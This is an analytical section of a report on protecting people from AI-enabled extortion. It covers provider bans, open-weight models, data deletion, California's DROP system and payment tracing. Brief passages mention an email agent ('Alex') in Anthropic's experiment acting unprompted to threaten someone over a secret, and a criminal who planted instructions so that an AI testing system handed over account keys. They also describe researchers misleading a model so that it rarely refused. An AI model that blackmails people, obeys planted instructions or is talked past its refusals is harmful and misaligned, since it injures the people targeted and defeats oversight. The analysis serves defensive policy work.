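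## Protecting secrets and limiting the tools

Technical measures can make extortion less profitable without a court having to find the operator or punish the target. Searching for secrets is worthwhile for the operator only if the expected payment exceeds the search cost plus the expected punishment. A safeguard can therefore help by raising the search cost or the chance of being caught, or by lowering the chance that the search finds a usable secret or that the target pays.

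When a search cost $2, one search in ten found a secret, and half of those secrets led to payment, the smallest profitable payment was $40. Doubling the search cost or halving either of the two chances raises that to $80. Doing all three raises it to $320, so several modest safeguards together can achieve more than a single good one.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

AI providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor accounts with classifiers (programs that flag suspicious activity) and human investigators, and ban users who break the rules. Refusals and bans mainly raise a blackmailer's search cost, while passing evidence to the police raises the chance that the blackmailer is caught.

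Refusals are a weak defence against searching for secrets, because a useful mail assistant also has to read someone's mail and describe the people in it. Carlini and colleagues had a model look for social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination. They misled it about their purpose, and it refused to search only 1,067 pages, or 1.3 per cent. A request to write a threat reveals more about the user's purpose. An operator who is refused can write one threat by hand, but would struggle to write a thousand tailored ones and answer all the replies.

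Monitoring can catch a pattern that is not visible in any single request. After the 2025 case involving 17 organisations, Anthropic built a classifier for similar activity and gave the authorities technical details of the attack, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other extortion cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted stolen material on a public website to press for a ransom. Another criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from a company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale.

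OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a later case in which a fake dating agency in Cambodia used both a chatbot and manual prompting to draw in young men in Indonesia. A romance scam relies on deception instead of a threat, but keeping up the conversation is similar work to bargaining with an extortion victim.

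Anthropic's total bans have grown quickly. Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) give the figures for 2025, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported the latest figures in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (3%) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3%) |
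| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) |

These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they don't show how many extorters it caught. The successful appeals suggest that tens of thousands of people lost their accounts by mistake.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a better idea of the criminals in a narrower study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic's most capable models now block some requests immediately, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. A verification programme lets security professionals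 continue with legitimate work that resembles an attack.

A ban deters more the sooner it comes. Suppose replacing a banned account costs an operator $20. If the provider closes each account after ten searches, the bans add $2 to the cost of a search and raise the smallest profitable payment from $40 to $80. If the provider takes 1,000 searches to notice, they add only two cents per search.

Bans are even less effective against someone using a stolen account key, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen keys. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may also use different models for different parts of an operation. Each provider then has only part of the evidence.

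Providers also lose money by enforcing their rules. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

### How much time the safeguards buy

This monitoring doesn't cover an operator who downloads a model and runs it on private machines. Samusenko reports that extortion gangs are moving from outside AI services to their own tools, which lowers the risk that a provider will block them. TITAN says its pricing system already works this way.

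In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 tests, downloadable models could search photographs for sensitive information, but only a closed model, available only through its developer's service, reliably found the affair. Safeguards on closed models therefore covered the search that mattered most for blackmail. That protection has probably gone, because the test is a year and a half old and downloadable models are estimated to trail closed ones by less than that. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

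These gaps are only a rough guide to how long safeguards on closed models could delay a new ability, because both estimates measure other skills. If the first model able to bargain with thousands of people and collect their payments unaided were closed, operators might have to wait three to seven months for a downloadable equivalent. Even then, they would need expensive hardware to run the largest downloadable models.

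Many criminals, including the ShinyHunters affiliates and FulcrumSec, have kept using closed models despite the alternatives, so safeguards can still catch some extorters. But a provider can only report misuse of its own service, so its reports can't show what share of extorters it catches.

### Keeping less mail and encrypting it

Potential targets can reduce the chance that a search finds anything, whichever model the operator uses. Deleting old messages is the simplest way, but it also leaves the operator less to read.

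Suppose a mailbox holds ten years of mail and a secret is equally likely to be in any of those years. Deleting everything more than a year old cuts the chance of finding a secret from one in ten to one in 100. But it also cuts the search cost from $2 to 20 cents, so the smallest profitable payment stays at $40.

The deletion still protects nine out of ten people whose secrets the operator would have found. It also makes the operator's other costs matter more. With $1 of expected punishment per search, the smallest profitable payment rises from $60 to $240. The deletion does little for someone whose affair is still going on, because the recent messages would reveal it.

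Deletion also destroys evidence that other people need, such as the recorded phone calls that incriminated Enron. A worker who complains of harassment may need messages from three years ago, and an employee who deletes a blackmailer's demand may have nothing to show the police. Companies facing a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant records, so a fixed deletion schedule needs exceptions.

Encryption stops people without the key from reading messages that they intercept or steal from a server, but it doesn't stop someone who controls a device on which the owner can read them, as the attacker does in Carlini and colleagues' scenario. In the mailbox case, if the employee alone had held the key, the administrator couldn't have read the messages but also couldn't have found the invoice. An employee who lost the key might also lose years of mail.

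### Limiting AI assistants

An AI assistant that reads a whole mailbox can find secrets that nobody asked it to look for. A company can make this less likely by giving an agent that handles invoices access only to messages from suppliers. The company can also require a person to approve outgoing messages, which would stop a threat before it reached its target. Alex, the email agent at the fictional company in Anthropic's experiment, had neither restriction.

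Access limits also reduce what an outsider can get by taking over the assistant. If an assistant can see only supplier mail, someone who hijacks it can't use it to read about an affair. Anthropic describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the account keys it held. Samusenko mentions a malicious program that intercepts data from people using Claude's desktop application.

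The restrictions make the assistant less useful. It will miss an invoice a colleague forwards, and approving every routine reply takes up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Requiring approval only for messages to new contacts would be less tiresome, but it would let through a threat to a colleague. The administrator in the mailbox case could also approve the demand, so approval works better against an agent acting unprompted than against a dishonest operator.

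### California's deletion system for data brokers

An operator without access to anyone's mail can still buy personal information from data brokers. Brokers may hold precise locations and browsing histories, according to *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), a release from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy. The law blog Byte Back also lists data about health, family and friends, and inferences about religion and politics. Location records that put two coworkers' phones at the same hotel every Thursday might reveal an affair even if the operator never sees their messages.

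In January 2026 California opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that brokers have had to process these requests since 1 August and have 45 days to delete matching records. A broker that acquires the information again must delete it again, and may not sell new information about that person, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. Four American states regulate brokers, but only California has such a system, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* (2026).

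Previously, most brokers received few deletion requests. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that 145 brokers had received none and another 130 had received fewer than 100. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is a large improvement for those who signed up, but they make up only about 1.5 per cent of the state's population.

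The deletion figures also depend on the brokers' honesty. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that they come from the brokers' own reports and that independent audits don't start until 2028. A broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt information, backup copies and anything the person gave it directly. A broker that never registers doesn't receive the requests. The regulator pursues such companies, but one recent fine for registering late was only $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers comply.

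Even full compliance with DROP wouldn't hide information on the open web. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), public records are exempt, and the profiling agent that Chen and colleagues built used public pages. DROP therefore lowers the chance of finding a secret mainly for operators who buy data.

Researchers could measure the size of that effect with a randomized experiment, but not by counting deletions. They could help a random half of a group of volunteers sign up at once and ask the others to wait six months. They could then give an agent a small budget for buying data and compare how many embarrassing facts it found about each half.

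Signing up for DROP takes less than ten minutes, and the system scrambles users' contact details before brokers match them.

### Blocking intimate images

If an extorter already has the secret, the target can still make exposure less harmful or less likely, which lowers the chance that they pay. Image-matching services do this for intimate pictures. The owner's device computes a digital fingerprint of the picture. The service passes only the fingerprint to participating websites, which compare new uploads with it and block matches. NCMEC runs Take It Down for pictures of people under 18, and the British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII for adults.

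Suppose exposure would cost a target $1,000, and the chance of exposure is 50 per cent if the target refuses to pay and 20 per cent if the target pays. Paying the blackmailer is then worth at most $300 to the target. If a blocking service halves both chances, paying is worth at most $150. This can affect the decision only if the target knows about the service, and a frightened teenager may pay before finding out.

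Matching works only on the websites that take part, and it can miss a picture that someone has changed. It also can't stop an extorter from sending the picture to a parent over an encrypted messaging service, because the company can't see the messages. It doesn't help when the secret is an affair described in emails. The number of uploads that matching blocks is a useful measure of how much it protects privacy, but it doesn't show how many people refused to pay because of it.

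### Tracing payments

Tracing payments raises an extortionist's chance of being caught. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so investigators can follow money from one address to another, but the ledger doesn't show who owns them. In the JadePuffer case, Clark could see what the wallet had received but not who controlled it. To find that out, investigators usually need the money to reach an exchange that knows its customer's identity and will answer a police request.

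Small demands hinder tracing less if the police can link them. If identifying an operator costs $20,000 and the police connect 10,000 payments of $50 to that operator, the cost comes to $2 per payment. This reverses the advantage that operators get from attacking many people at once, although the police still need enough targets to report the payments.

Tracing also puts the target's privacy at risk. A public ledger preserves the target's payment too, and anyone who connects the target to the sending address may ask what the money was for.

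### Telling the secret first

A target can also make the threat useless by disclosing the secret. In 2009 a television producer demanded $2 million from the American talk show host David Letterman to keep quiet about his affairs with women who worked on his show. Letterman went to the authorities and told his audience about the affairs and the demand. The producer later pleaded guilty to attempted grand larceny and went to jail.

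Whether this is sensible depends on how far the target trusts the extorter. Suppose that the employee in the mailbox case faces a $5,000 demand and would lose $20,000 if somebody else told the spouse. A confession might do less damage, say $12,000. With the earlier chances of exposure (50 per cent after refusing and 5 per cent after paying the administrator, or 90 and 60 per cent with an anonymous operator), the expected losses are:

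| Who makes the demand | Refuse | Pay $5,000 | Tell the spouse first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known administrator | $10,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Anonymous operator | $18,000 | $17,000 | $12,000 |

The employee does best to pay if the demand comes from the administrator and to confess if it comes from the anonymous operator. An operator whose promises nobody believes can therefore lose both the payment and the secret.

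Confessing a secret is a poor defense against extortion when the person told might react with violence. A gay teenager with hostile parents can't be expected to come out to them to defeat an extorter. Confession also removes the threat only for the people the target tells. If someone confesses an affair to a spouse, an agent that has read their email may still be able to threaten to tell an employer who would object too.

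### Denying a secret that is true

Convincing fakes might let a target refuse to pay and still keep the secret. If anyone can fake evidence of an affair, a blackmailed employee can tell their spouse that the messages are forgeries. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). If enough recipients doubted true secrets, targets would pay less to hide them.

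Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea using politicians' scandals in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), which reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. When politicians falsely dismissed written reports of real scandals as misinformation, their support rose. The same claim helped them little when the scandal was shown on video. AI-made video has improved since those experiments, so people may now find denials of video more believable.

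A spouse is also harder to fool than a stranger reading about a politician, because the spouse can ask to see the employee's phone and may remember the evenings the messages describe.

Many mail systems attach a digital signature to outgoing messages to combat spam, and the signature can still show years later that a stolen message is genuine. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed that Google regularly publish its old signing keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old message, so the signature would no longer prove the message was genuine. Journalists would also lose a way of checking leaked mail, including mail that exposed serious wrongdoing.

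But fakes also let extorters threaten people who have no usable secret. In the earlier example, that advantage would disappear only if doubt about what is real cut the share of targets who pay from a half to one in twenty. Such a large drop seems unlikely when the fakes concern something as frightening as child abuse, as in the video-call scheme that Segal described, because the target may pay before finding out whether anyone believes the accusation.

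The benefits and harms also fall on different people. An adulterer gains a possible excuse, while a faithful spouse who had nothing to fear can now receive a demand.
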